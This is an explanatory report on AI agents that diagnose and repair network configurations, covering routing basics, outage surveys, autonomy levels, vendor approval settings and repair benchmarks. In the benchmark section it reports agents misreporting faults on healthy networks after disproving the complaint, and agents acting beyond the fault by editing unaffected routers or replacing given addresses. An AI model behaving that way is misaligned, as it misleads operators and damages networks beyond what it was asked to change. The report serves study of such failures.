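# AI that changes network configurations automatically: failures and safeguards

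## How networks are configured, and how changes break them

A computer network is a set of devices that pass traffic to one another, each following written settings called its configuration. People used to write nearly all of these settings, often with the help of scripts. Network operators now also use AI systems to diagnose faults and draft corrections, and some let an AI agent apply the corrections to working equipment. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, read the results and take further steps without a new instruction each time.

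A configuration change is any edit to the settings that control how network equipment handles traffic. These edits are routine, but they are also one of the most common causes of network failures. Many of the best-documented failures came from people or from ordinary automation, meaning programs that carry out fixed instructions. They are still useful evidence about AI, because a router applies a wrong setting the same way whether a person, a script or an AI wrote it.

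### Routers, filters and routes

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry a source and a destination address. A router joins several links. It looks up each packet's destination in a table and sends the packet out on the link listed there. The table groups addresses into ranges called prefixes. For example, the prefix 10.3.0.0/16 covers the 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.3. If several entries match a packet, the router uses the one with the narrowest range.

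A firewall decides whether a packet may pass. It compares the packet with an ordered list of rules and acts on the first one that matches. Each rule permits or denies traffic by source, destination or type of service. Most equipment drops a packet that matches no rule. Routers can apply the same kind of list, usually called an "access list".

Routers fill their tables by exchanging routes. Inside one organisation they often use OSPF (Open Shortest Path First). Each router sends out a description of its own links, and the others pass it on until every router has the same map of the network. Each router then uses the map to compute the shortest path to each destination. When a link fails, the routers at its ends send new descriptions and the rest recompute their paths.

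Separate networks, such as two internet providers, exchange routes using BGP (Border Gateway Protocol). Each network announces to its neighbours the prefixes it can reach and the chain of networks leading to each one. Neighbours receive only these announcements, not a map. A routing policy is the set of rules a router uses to choose which announcements to accept, prefer and pass on. A company with two internet providers, for instance, needs a rule against repeating one provider's routes to the other. Without it, traffic between the two providers could flow through the company's much smaller links.

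An edit to any of these rules, whether they govern packets or routes, is a policy change.

OSPF and BGP belong to the control plane, the part of the network that works out routes. The data plane forwards packets using the table that the control plane has prepared. A router may hold a valid route to a destination and still drop every packet sent along it. Monitoring can miss this failure because much of a network's telemetry (the measurements, logs and alarms that its devices report) concerns the control plane and the hardware, such as whether neighbouring routers are in contact, whether links are up and how busy the processor is.

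### A one-word change

Suppose a company has three routers in a row. R1 serves the head office, R3 serves a branch, and R2 sits between them. The branch's computers have addresses that begin with 10.3, and the routers' own management addresses begin with 10.0.0. R2 applies this list, in the syntax of Cisco routers, to the traffic it forwards towards R3:

```
ip access-list extended TO-BRANCH
 10 permit ip any 10.3.0.0 0.0.255.255
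 20 permit ip any 10.0.0.0 0.0.0.255
interface GigabitEthernet0/2
 ip access-group TO-BRANCH out
```

Line 10 lets traffic from anywhere reach the branch's computers (the second number marks the part of the address that may vary). Line 20 lets traffic reach R3 itself, so the head office can monitor it. The last two lines attach the list to the link that leads to R3.

Now someone changes "permit" to "deny" in line 10. R2 drops every packet bound for a branch computer. Packets from the branch still reach the head office, since the list covers only one direction, but the replies never arrive, so no connection works.

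The monitoring screen still shows no fault. The link between R2 and R3 is up. The two routers still exchange OSPF messages because, on this equipment, an outbound list does not apply to packets that the router itself creates. R1 therefore still has a valid route to the branch. Line 20 lets the monitoring server reach R3, which answers normally. R2 does not log the dropped packets as errors, since line 10 now requires it to drop them. The only evidence on the devices is a rising counter beside that rule and unusually low traffic on the link. Trying to open a connection from the head office to a branch computer would reveal the fault immediately.

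The same word in a filter on BGP announcements would cause a fault in the control plane. The neighbouring router would lose its route to the branch, but the BGP session between the two routers would stay up.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, which depends on how much traffic the rule matches, where the rule stands in the list and how many places use the list. If line 10 read "10.0.0.0 0.255.255.255", it would cover 16.8 million addresses instead of 65,536. A change to a list attached to forty links affects all forty. When an engineer deletes a rule, the packets it used to match fall through to the next rule, or to the default drop at the end. Routing protocols can then spread the effects to routers that nobody edited. Yet an engineer can rename every list on a device, in an edit of a thousand lines, without changing the path of any packet. Operators care about the blast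 radius, the share of devices, customers or traffic that a faulty change can affect, and they cannot determine it from the edit alone.

### How people make a change

Most large organisations have a set procedure for changes. An engineer files a request describing what will change, on which devices and why, how to test the result and how to undo it. A second engineer reviews the request and compares the old configuration with the new one. The team then schedules the change for a maintenance window, an agreed period, often at night, when few people depend on the network and staff are available. During the window, an engineer notes how the network is behaving, applies the change, runs the tests and reverses the change if they fail. The engineer then records what happened so that anyone investigating a later fault can see what changed and when.

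Review and testing catch different errors. If a change was requested because the company was closing a branch, a reviewer who did not know which branch used 10.3 might approve the "deny" in line 10, but a test connection to the branch that used 10.3 would still fail. A test covers only the paths that someone thought to try, though, and a reviewer may remember one that the tester forgot. In an emergency, teams commonly shorten the process to a quick spoken approval and write the record afterwards.

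Emergencies also call for remediation, which is any action that ends a fault, such as restarting a device, moving traffic to another link or editing a configuration. The term describes an action's purpose, while "policy change" describes what someone edits, so an action can be both, as when someone restores "permit" in line 10. Restarting a frozen router is only remediation, since it changes no rules, and blocking a newly forbidden service is only a policy change, since it fixes no fault. The distinction matters when an operator decides what to automate. A needless restart usually interrupts service for a few minutes, but a mistaken policy change stays in force until someone notices it and may open a path that the company meant to keep closed.

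### How many outages come from changes

The Uptime Institute, a research and advisory company for the data centre industry, asks operators every year what caused their outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports the latest survey, from February and March 2026. Networking was the most common cause of IT service outages, named by 23% of 403 respondents, just ahead of power. Among the 122 respondents whose organisations had suffered a significant or worse network outage in the past three years, 41% put configuration or change management failures among the most common causes. Hardware failures and failures at outside network providers followed, at 34% each.

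The 41% is the share of respondents who chose changes as a cause, not the share of network outages that changes caused. Each respondent could choose up to three causes. The figure was nine points lower than in 2025, which Donnellan and colleagues suggest may reflect a relative increase in other causes. But with only 122 answers, chance alone could move the result by about nine points in either direction, so the fall may not be real.

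Configuration is also often named as a cause of outages outside networking. Among 74 respondents with major outages of IT systems or software, 51% named configuration or change management, and 53% named faults in software and firmware. These causes can be hard to separate. Donnellan and colleagues point out that an outage after a misconfigured update may stem from a software defect, an incorrect change or a failed test. In the same survey, 199 respondents answered a question about how human error had contributed to outages. The most common answer, chosen by 59%, was that staff had failed to follow procedures.

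In a separate Uptime survey from 2025, power problems were the most common cause of operators' most recent impactful outages, at 45%. That survey covered failures of data centres themselves, where a broken power supply stops everything, rather than failures of the services that run on them. Neither survey separates changes typed by a person from changes applied by a script or an AI agent, so neither gives a baseline failure rate to compare AI against. The surveys do show outages becoming rarer, with half of operators in 2025 reporting an impactful outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020.

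### The outages of November 2026

Against that background, a run of failures at large American organisations in mid-November 2026 looked alarming, and many people blamed AI.

Microsoft's email service failed first, on Thursday 12 November, and stayed down for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a dormant Windows defect in the gateway servers the service uses. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had shifted onto the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Servers stopped responding, and the service automatically redistributed their traffic. This is ordinary automation that normally protects users, but the system was already short of capacity. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, likens the result, which engineers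 call a cascading failure, to a junction where the traffic light fails and the diverted cars jam the surrounding streets.

The next day a change to a network halted air travel. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) telecommunications network, had been installing a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to the FAA timeline in Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026), instability spread at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time to 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft en route, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

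The parties disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. It said a recent switch from copper to fibre had worsened the problem, which set off a flood of messages. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the trouble came from a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to the Associated Press' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes Bedford as blaming "a bad installation and a bad configuration", and reports that he also blamed a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements combined. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the new device, replied that the device was a bridge between old circuit-based equipment and modern packet networks, not a router, and that it "performed exactly as it was configured".

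HPE and Bedford could both be right. R2 in the example above also did exactly what its configuration required. The FAA's figures show how much depended on the surroundings. Burke said that 68 similar installations had caused no trouble, but that this one produced about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and destabilised much older equipment elsewhere. The work also took place on a Friday afternoon, not overnight. In all of these accounts the contractor made the change, and L3Harris's statement does not mention AI.

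The remaining failures were shorter or less well explained. On Monday 16 November, Chase Bank blamed an internal software bug for delayed transactions, and United Airlines lost some pilot applications for half an hour. On Tuesday, Apple blamed its failure on a faulty internal update, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down, but officials did not explain why.

Complaints to Downdetector, a website where people report outages, rose sharply. Walker gives nearly 6 million US reports for the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) puts the seven-day figure a day later at 6.4 million, four times a typical week. Microsoft's outage drew nearly 3.9 million of those, about three-fifths, so the record was due more to the failure of one very widely used service than to the number of outages.

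Walker counted three major outages in the 30 days to 16 November, compared with a typical five. Gioino, writing two days later, reported that the 30-day count was typical because October had been quiet. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector's data cannot show whether it was, because it records complaints, not causes.

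By then suspicion of AI had spread well beyond social media. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the failures. Kitson (2026) reported in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* that officials were countering speculation about "everything from malicious actors to unchecked AI". Most of the specialists who spoke to Walker saw little connection between the failures. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software monitoring company Honeycomb, said they were cascading failures of a kind that engineers have known for decades and had nothing to do with AI-written code. But David Woods, who studies systems engineering at Ohio State University, complained that organisations in a hurry were cutting out cross-checks and tests.

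It is harder to rule out that AI contributed indirectly. AI models have recently found thousands of security flaws in existing software, and organisations are rushing to repair them. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and pointed to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. Senator Mark Warner gave a similar explanation. More patching could plausibly make failures more frequent in general, but it doesn't explain this week's outages well. Microsoft described a dormant defect, and the FAA described a faulty installation. Apple's update may have been a security patch, and Chase's bug may have arrived in one, but neither company is reported to have said so.

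## From suggested fixes to automatic ones

An AI system that works on network faults may have no power to change the network, full power, or something in between. The branch office, for example, lost its connections when someone changed line 10 of R2's list from "permit" to "deny". The most limited system only explains the fault. It connects the branch's complaints with the rising counter beside line 10 and tells an engineer that the rule is dropping the traffic. The next also recommends restoring "permit", and the engineer types the change. With more authority, the system prepares the change itself and applies it once the engineer approves. An operator can also let it apply the change without waiting for approval if the repair falls within set limits, such as one access list on one branch router. With the most authority, the system may act anywhere in the network, for example by rerouting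 the head office's traffic while it investigates.

The biggest difference is between systems that act only after approval and systems that act without it, within set limits. The second kind makes unreviewed changes, which no person examines before they reach the live network. People still set the limits, but they do so before a fault occurs, without knowing which change the system will choose. Such a system usually runs as a closed loop, in which it observes the network, decides, acts and observes again without waiting for a person.

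Philippe Ensarguet, a vice-president at the French operator Orange, describes a similar progression in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), in which AI first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within defined boundaries and finally coordinates work across the network. Ensarguet argues that operators should earn trust and prove the business value at each step instead of treating autonomy as the goal.

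### The six levels of autonomy

TM Forum, an association of telecoms operators and their suppliers, has turned this progression into a scale from 0 to 5. The scale divides the running of a network into five activities and assigns each to people, to the system or to both. This is the assignment in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024):

| Level | Sets the goal | Observes | Analyses | Decides | Acts |
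|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual operation and maintenance | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1: Assisted operation and maintenance | People | Both | People | People | Both |
| 2: Partial autonomous network | People | Both | Both | People | System |
| 3: Conditional autonomous network | People | System | Both | Both | System |
| 4: High autonomous network | Both | System | System | System | System |
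| 5: Full autonomous network | System | System | System | System | System |

At Level 0 the system helps with monitoring, but people handle every response to events. At Level 1 it runs specific, repetitive subtasks configured in advance. At Level 2 it runs closed loops for particular units under certain conditions, following fixed rules. At Level 3 it detects changes as they happen and adjusts itself in some parts of the network, under policies that people can reprogram. Level 4 extends this across several parts of the network, with AI models that predict problems and keep learning. Level 5 covers all services, all parts of the network (including those of partner companies) and every stage from planning to repair.

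The levels do not show whether a person reviews each change. At Level 2, people decide and the system acts, but people make the decision when they write the rule, so the system can then run a closed loop and make changes without review. At Level 4, TM Forum aims for at least 90% of the sub-scenarios in fault management to be handled automatically, but still requires manual review of certain repairs.

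Levels 1 to 4 apply only to "select scenarios". A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as managing faults in the radio network that serves mobile phones. An operator with two scenarios at Level 4 may still be at Level 2 or 3 overall, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026).

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, doubt that any single scale can show when a system should be trusted to make changes. They profile systems on five properties, including how a system forms decisions, what information it has about the network and how much authority it has. A system can advance on one property without advancing on another. For instance, a language model might interpret an engineer's request far better than older software does but still have no reliable way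 to predict how its proposed change would affect traffic.

### Repairs that follow fixed rules

Operators automated repairs long before they had language models. The best published record comes from Facebook, now Meta, whose data centres used software to watch for switches that stopped responding or had inconsistent settings. The software could restart a port (the socket where a cable connects), restart the whole device, or erase and restore its storage. If the repair failed, the software opened a ticket for a person. Meza, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, report its results for April 2018:

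| Device | Faults repaired automatically | Average wait before repair | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switch, which connects the servers in one rack | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.9 seconds |
| Fabric switch, which connects racks | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.5 seconds |
| Core device, which connects data centres | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

The core devices did worse because many ran their manufacturers' own software, which was incompatible with the repair system. The other two types had long waits because engineers chose to give those repairs a low priority.

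The repairs were simple. Half of them turned a port off and on again. Another 32.4% restarted a service and reconnected after a configuration file backup failed, a fault that need not disrupt traffic. In a further 8.5%, the software collected details of a broken fan or an unresponsive device and called a technician. The success rates for rack and fabric switches are so high that they seem to count some of these handovers as repairs.

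Restarting a port is well suited to this kind of automation because the symptom is easy to recognise and the remedy is always the same. The restart interrupts one link for a few seconds and leaves every setting as it was, and the software can check almost immediately whether the port has recovered. Facebook's newer networks also connected each rack switch to four fabric switches, so traffic usually had another route. A port can be restarted without knowing which traffic the company wants to allow. Someone repairing R2's list would need to know this, because a "deny" rule may be a mistake or a deliberate block.

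Meza and colleagues also studied thousands of incidents from 2011 to 2018 that the repair software had neither detected nor fixed. Maintenance work caused 17% of them, while misconfiguration and faulty hardware caused 13% each. Engineers never determined the cause of 29%. In January 2012, for example, a core device began sending all its traffic down a single path after a software upgrade, and the overload took down a data centre. Engineers immediately tried to return to the old software, but the load stayed unbalanced until one of them reset the load balancer by hand and changed a setting. The outage lasted four hours, and a script that only reversed the latest upgrade would not have ended it.

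Facebook's older networks, which lacked much of this automation, had 2.8 times as many incidents as the newer ones. The newer networks also used simpler switches and a different layout, so only part of the difference can be due to the repair software. Working practices changed too. Before 2014, Facebook often repaired devices without first moving traffic off them, and a repair that went wrong could disrupt a large volume of traffic.

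Even a simple repair can do harm when a network has little spare capacity. Suppose three of a rack switch's four links are working and one of them starts to corrupt packets. Switching it off stops the corruption but forces all the rack's traffic onto the other two, which may be too much for them to carry. Researchers built several systems to estimate such effects before choosing a repair. NetPilot (2012) predicted the load on the remaining links before it switched off or restarted suspect equipment. CorrOpt (2017) disabled a corrupting link only if every rack switch kept a minimum number of paths to the rest of the network. It also advised technicians on how to repair the disabled links, and a large cloud provider used this part of the system in more than seventy data centres. A later system, SWARM, ranked possible repairs by their estimated effect on users' connection speeds. All three used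 models of the network, without a language model, and chose from a known set of repairs.

### What current products may do without approval

Products on sale in 2026 range from tools that run fixed repairs like Facebook's to AI agents that choose their own commands. The makers' documentation shows which actions need a person's approval, although the defaults can be confusing.

HPE sells Marvis, a system that monitors office networks and recommends or makes repairs. HPE's *Self-Driving Marvis Actions* describes nine kinds of automatic action. HPE writes that permission for them is off by default, but the same page lists exceptions. By default, Marvis restarts stuck switch ports and ports that have lost their connection to an internet provider. A third action, which concerns how Wi-Fi avoids channels used by radar, is also on by default, and customers cannot turn it off.

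The other six need a customer's permission, which covers a whole organisation or a single site. Once a customer grants it, Marvis does not seek approval for each repair. It may then:

- shut down a port where it finds a loop in the network, or an unauthorised server handing out addresses;
- add a missing virtual network (a label that keeps groups of users apart on shared equipment) to a switch port;
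- change the channels and bandwidth that Wi-Fi access points use;
- upgrade the software on access points, or the backup software on some routers.

Unlike a restart, adding a virtual network makes a lasting change to the configuration. The effect of shutting a port can also outlast the fault, because an administrator who removes a loop still has to turn the port back on.

HPE limits some of the damage Marvis can do. Marvis stops after three failed restarts of a port and leaves the problem open for a person. It upgrades only one device in any 24 hours, when few people are using the site. After a repair, it monitors for the original fault and reopens the case if the fault returns. This check is narrower than looking for regressions, which are network behaviours that worked before the fix and that the fix broke.

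Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent for people who run services on Microsoft's cloud, has far more freedom to act. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* states that the agent can run any command in the cloud's command-line tool, including commands that modify configurations. It may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. It runs read-only commands immediately. Commands that change something wait for an administrator in Review mode, but run immediately in Autonomous mode if the agent has the necessary permissions.

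Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for incidents on production systems. It advises teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch to Autonomous only for patterns that they consistently approve. Review is also the agent's general default. But when a team writes an incident response plan, that plan defaults to Autonomous and overrides the general setting. A team that accepts both defaults could therefore get unreviewed changes during production incidents, where Microsoft recommends Review. An earlier Microsoft product update described an agent that by default never changed cloud resources without explicit human approval.

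Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has also moved from suggesting fixes towards making them. Its DevOps Agent starts investigating automatically when an alert arrives, looks for a cause and proposes a plan, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*. In one workflow AWS has published, a second AI tool turns the plan into edited code, a developer reviews the edit, and their approval starts the deployment. The agent could only read customers' systems until August 2026, when AWS let customers give it permission to make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, dates the update to 25 August.

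Cisco, one of the largest makers of network equipment, says that agents in its AI Canvas workspace investigate faults and draw up repair plans, while staff review the findings and approve the actions. Cisco's *From signal to action* describes a more flexible arrangement in which customers decide where agents may act alone, where they need approval and where they may not act. Cisco says customers will get the most detailed controls, set by type of action, part of the network and time of day, as the product develops.

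A Marvis customer can read the list of repairs in advance and judge each one, whereas a customer using an agent that can run any command has to trust the agent's choice and the permissions that limit it. According to Zhang and colleagues, most systems for telecoms networks use language models to gather evidence and draft changes, while separate controllers and checks govern what reaches the equipment.

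### What operators run today

Telecoms operators have been slower to hand over control than their announcements suggest. An industry survey called the AI-Native Telco Index found few genuinely agentic systems in live networks worldwide, according to *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (Pearce, 2026). *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, November 2026) describes operators using agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, with the longer-term ambition of letting them act without people. In *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (2026), the research firm Analysys Mason says many operators are stuck with trials that look compelling in controlled conditions but cannot progress to live networks.

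NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, has one of the clearer examples of an AI agent that applies fixes itself. In June 2026, it obtained a TM Forum Level 4 validation with its supplier Ericsson for a system that handles a single weather problem, in which layers of air sometimes bend radio signals and weaken wireless broadband. Ericsson told Telecoms Tech News that the agent predicts the loss of quality, isolates the cause, and writes and applies a fix. It can also return the network to its earlier configuration, which is called a rollback. No person intervenes "in the standard operational flow", but that phrase does not specify how often events fall outside the flow. The system's validation score of 4.0 measures how much of the job it performs, not how often its fixes are right.

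China Mobile reports gains on a much larger scale. It says that reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres has cut the staff needed for back-office operations and maintenance by more than 30%, and the average time to repair faults and resolve complaints by 30%. In the United States, T-Mobile made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected, according to its technology chief, John Saw. Both accounts appear in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, which draws on a TM Forum report from March 2026. They describe live networks, but neither separates the work of AI agents from ordinary automation. In a regional trial, the Indonesian operator Telkomsel reported a 6% shorter repair time and 12.6% less lost wireless traffic.

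Estimates for the whole industry vary widely. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said that their company operated at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The consultancy Accenture put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, whereas TM Forum places most between Levels 2 and 3. The gap may be partly due to measurement, as Fierce Network reports that TM Forum has found its own assessment tool too subjective and is revising it. TM Forum also reports that 81% of operators aim to reach Level 4 or above by 2030, while Accenture found that 22% expect to do so.

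### Why operators automate, and why they hold back

Operators' main motive for automating is to cut costs, followed by finding and repairing faults faster, according to TM Forum's survey. They struggle to increase revenue, and automation lets fewer people run the same network. Some operators hope to resolve 95% of trouble tickets without a person, which they estimate would be possible with enough automation.

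Network operators also have more work than their staff can do. A large operator manages equipment from several manufacturers across millions of radio cells and service settings, and it receives more alarms in a day than a control room can usefully read. If a fix needs human approval and nobody reads the alarm, the fault stays in place. Facebook's software handled many minor faults of this sort, so the company's engineers could focus on those that needed judgement.

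People also make mistakes when they do the work themselves. Accidents such as disconnecting the wrong device caused 11% of the incidents that Meza and colleagues studied, and failure to follow procedures was the most common human factor in the Uptime Institute's survey. A tested script carries out the same steps each time. That advantage weakens when an AI agent composes a new fix for each fault, because nobody has tested that fix before, and how often such fixes are correct is a separate question.

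Operators mostly report benefits in speed and staffing. The figures from China Mobile and T-Mobile do not include how many automatic repairs were unnecessary or made a fault worse, so they are not enough to decide how much authority a system should have.

Some of the reasons operators give for caution concern a lack of evidence. Pearce describes a worry that an operator may be unable to prove what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. The NGMN Alliance, a group of mobile operators, said in August 2026 that the industry needs to agree on trustworthiness, explainability, governance and human oversight before it can use AI agents widely. More ordinary obstacles include old business and operations systems and a shortage of skilled staff, according to Accenture's study. Operators in TM Forum's research also report difficulty fitting new systems into their existing networks.

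For now, operators are automating routine cases and keeping people involved in the rest. Telecoms Tech News reports that none of the 50 operators followed by the research firm TeckNexus had removed human reviewers from exception handling. TM Forum, one of the industry's most active promoters of autonomy, now also urges operators to limit their agents' authority and check the agents' actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*).

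## How an AI system diagnoses a fault and writes a fix, and how often the fix is right

An AI agent repairs a network in a loop. It reads telemetry and configurations, locates the faulty device, identifies the cause, writes an edit and tests it, then submits the edit or investigates further. In tests, mostly on software copies of networks, agents usually notice that something is wrong but identify the cause less often. They often fail to write a fix that ends the fault without breaking something else.

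### The repair loop

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, built an agent that diagnoses and repairs faults in a simple loop. At each step, the language model briefly explains what it plans to do, picks one action and reads the result. It can list the routers, read a map of the network, read one router's configuration, see which requirements the network fails to meet, replace a passage in a configuration, run a check, undo its recent edits or submit its work. The agent has a fixed number of steps, 30 in the main tests. If it runs out, its edits so far count as its answer.

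In the branch office example, the agent would start from the requirement that the head office can reach addresses beginning with 10.3. The map would show that this traffic passes through R1, R2 and R3. The agent would read their configurations, find "deny" in line 10 of R2's list, change it to "permit", check that traffic could reach the branch again, and submit the fix.

That repair is easy because there are only three configurations and one fault, and the agent knows which requirement has failed. In practice, an agent may face hundreds of devices and several faults at once, and may start with only an alarm or a user's complaint.

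### Finding the faulty device

The device that raises an alarm may not be the one that has failed. When a site loses power, its equipment stops reporting, and the alarms come from working devices elsewhere that have lost contact with it. An agent that examines only those devices cannot find the fault. It has to consult the network map to work out what they have in common. Otherwise it may, for example, restart a healthy router that raised an alarm because its neighbour failed.

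*Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) describes a program that generates artificial floods of alarms with known causes. In a test on 40 incidents, a language model ranked the true cause first in 24, or 60%. A simple rule that used only the severity field of each alarm did slightly better, at 62.5%. An agent that could run its own searches made 263 and also scored 60%, at 2.7 times the cost of the model that answered from a single prompt. It searched records of recent changes more often than the network map.

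The NIKA benchmark separately scores detecting a fault, locating it and identifying its cause. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, recreated 150 incidents and ran each model on them twice. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 detected a fault in 89% of cases, located it in 68.7% and identified the cause in 55.3%. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, the figures were 74%, 36% and 22%.

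The GPT-5 agent located 97% of broken links, but only 58% of the faults in which a device or link was short of capacity or other resources. In those cases it tended to give vague explanations such as "link unstable", even when it had seen corrupted packets or overflowing queues that pointed to something more specific. A vague diagnosis can lead to a fix that doesn't address the cause. For example, restarting an "unstable" link might stop the errors for an hour, but they will return if the cable is damaged. Agents detected faults about as reliably in networks of around 100 devices as in networks of around 11, but in the larger networks they were worse at finding where the fault was and what had caused it.

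### Mistaking a design choice for a fault

A configuration records what a device should do but seldom why, so the agent usually can't tell from the configuration alone whether a rule like the "deny" in R2's list is a mistake. Unless the agent has some record of what the company wants, it has to guess from what is usual in other networks, and an unusual setting may be there for a good reason.

Agents are especially prone to misdiagnosis when nothing is broken. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 trouble reports about networks of 4 to 32 devices. In 72 of them, the user complains of a fault that does not exist. Two of the agents tested used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one used GPT-5. On the healthy networks, the agents reported a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs that produced an answer.

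The agents had usually disproved the complaint, for example by testing a supposedly failing connection and finding it stable. But they then kept searching until they found a harmless feature of the network to present as the cause. The agent with the highest rate of false faults had an extra library of diagnostic procedures, which Tseng and colleagues think gave it more things to report as faults.

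The wording of the complaint also made a large difference. When the user was unsure of the cause and gave no addresses or device names, the average rate of false faults rose to 47%. A specific complaint did less harm even when it was wrong, because an agent can test a specific claim and reject it. For the same reason, the agents handled real faults well when the user blamed the wrong device.

These agents only proposed repairs. An agent with permission to apply them could have changed a working network or removed an intentional restriction.

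### Writing and testing the edit

An agent that finds the right cause can still write a bad edit, such as one that reaches devices the fault did not affect. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) reports a small experiment with three faults, each affecting one of three routers. All nine repair attempts succeeded, but in each one the system sent commands to all three routers. Although the extra commands caused no failure in the tests, the same behavior in a larger network would let any mistake affect more devices.

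Agents can also overwrite settings they should leave alone. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 480 tasks on emulated routers. The agents had to set up network features rather than repair faults, but they edited and tested configurations in much the same way. In one run, an agent replaced the link addresses given in the task with its own addressing scheme. The scheme was consistent, but the configuration failed the tests that depended on the original addresses.

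A later edit can also undo an earlier one. In another run, an agent had to control how four routers reached three ranges of addresses. It attached a rule to one of a router's links to make the route to the first range look longer, so that other routers would prefer a different path. When it attached a second rule to the same link for another range, the router replaced the first rule without reporting an error. The agent discovered this when it checked the path to the first range. It restored the first rule, moved the second to a different router and completed the task.

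If the agent had tested only its latest edit, it would have missed the regression. A useful test must therefore check what worked before the edit as well as the original complaint. This is hard to do thoroughly. NetConfArena's tests check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass them all and still break connections the task did not mention.

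### The Cornetto benchmark

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, April 2026) introduces Cornetto, a benchmark built at ETH Zürich. It tests whether language models can repair large networks and counts any new faults they cause. Because operators keep their configurations private, the researchers generated working configurations for maps of real networks from a public collection. The networks have 20 to 754 nodes.

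The researchers then broke the configurations using 27 types of fault. One type gives a router the wrong identifying number for a BGP neighbour. Others set an extreme cost on an OSPF link, give the two ends of a link mismatched address ranges, or put a rule that denies all traffic at the top of an access list. They used each type alone and in 50 combinations of two to eight faults, chosen so that every feasible pair of types appeared at least once. They applied each of these 77 sets to a small, a medium and a large network, which gave 231 scenarios.

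The average network has about 16,100 lines of configuration. The faults alter only 0.44% of them but break 6.8% of the network's requirements on average, and almost half in the worst case.

The researchers used a network verifier to derive the requirements from the working version of each network. A verifier is a program that computes from configurations how traffic would flow and checks the result against stated requirements. A requirement may state that a router can or cannot reach a range of addresses, that its traffic must pass through a particular router on the way, or that its traffic must spread over a certain number of paths. The "cannot reach" requirements matter for security because a fix that restores traffic by opening a path that should stay closed would violate them.

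Each model received the map, the faulty configurations and a list of the broken requirements. It had to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and write the edits, all in one answer. It had no tools and could not test its work. The verifier then computed how the edited network would behave, and the researchers calculated two scores:

```
fix score       = restored / (restored + still broken + newly broken)
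regression rate = newly broken / (restored + still broken + newly broken)
```

Suppose a fault breaks 100 requirements. A fix restores 60 of them, leaves 40 broken and breaks 20 others that had been met. The three groups add up to 120, so the fix score is 60/120, or 50%, and the regression rate is 20/120, or 16.7%. If the fix had broken nothing new, it would have scored 60%.

The regression rate measures new damage relative to the size of the original problem, not the whole network, so a low rate after a large outage can still mean many newly broken connections. If a fault had broken 1,500 requirements, about the average in Cornetto, a regression rate of 3.5% would mean about 54 new failures when the fix restored or left broken all the rest.

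Seven of the nine models made useful repairs:

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Scenarios fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

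A model fully solved a scenario if it restored every broken requirement and broke no others. The best model did this about a quarter of the time.

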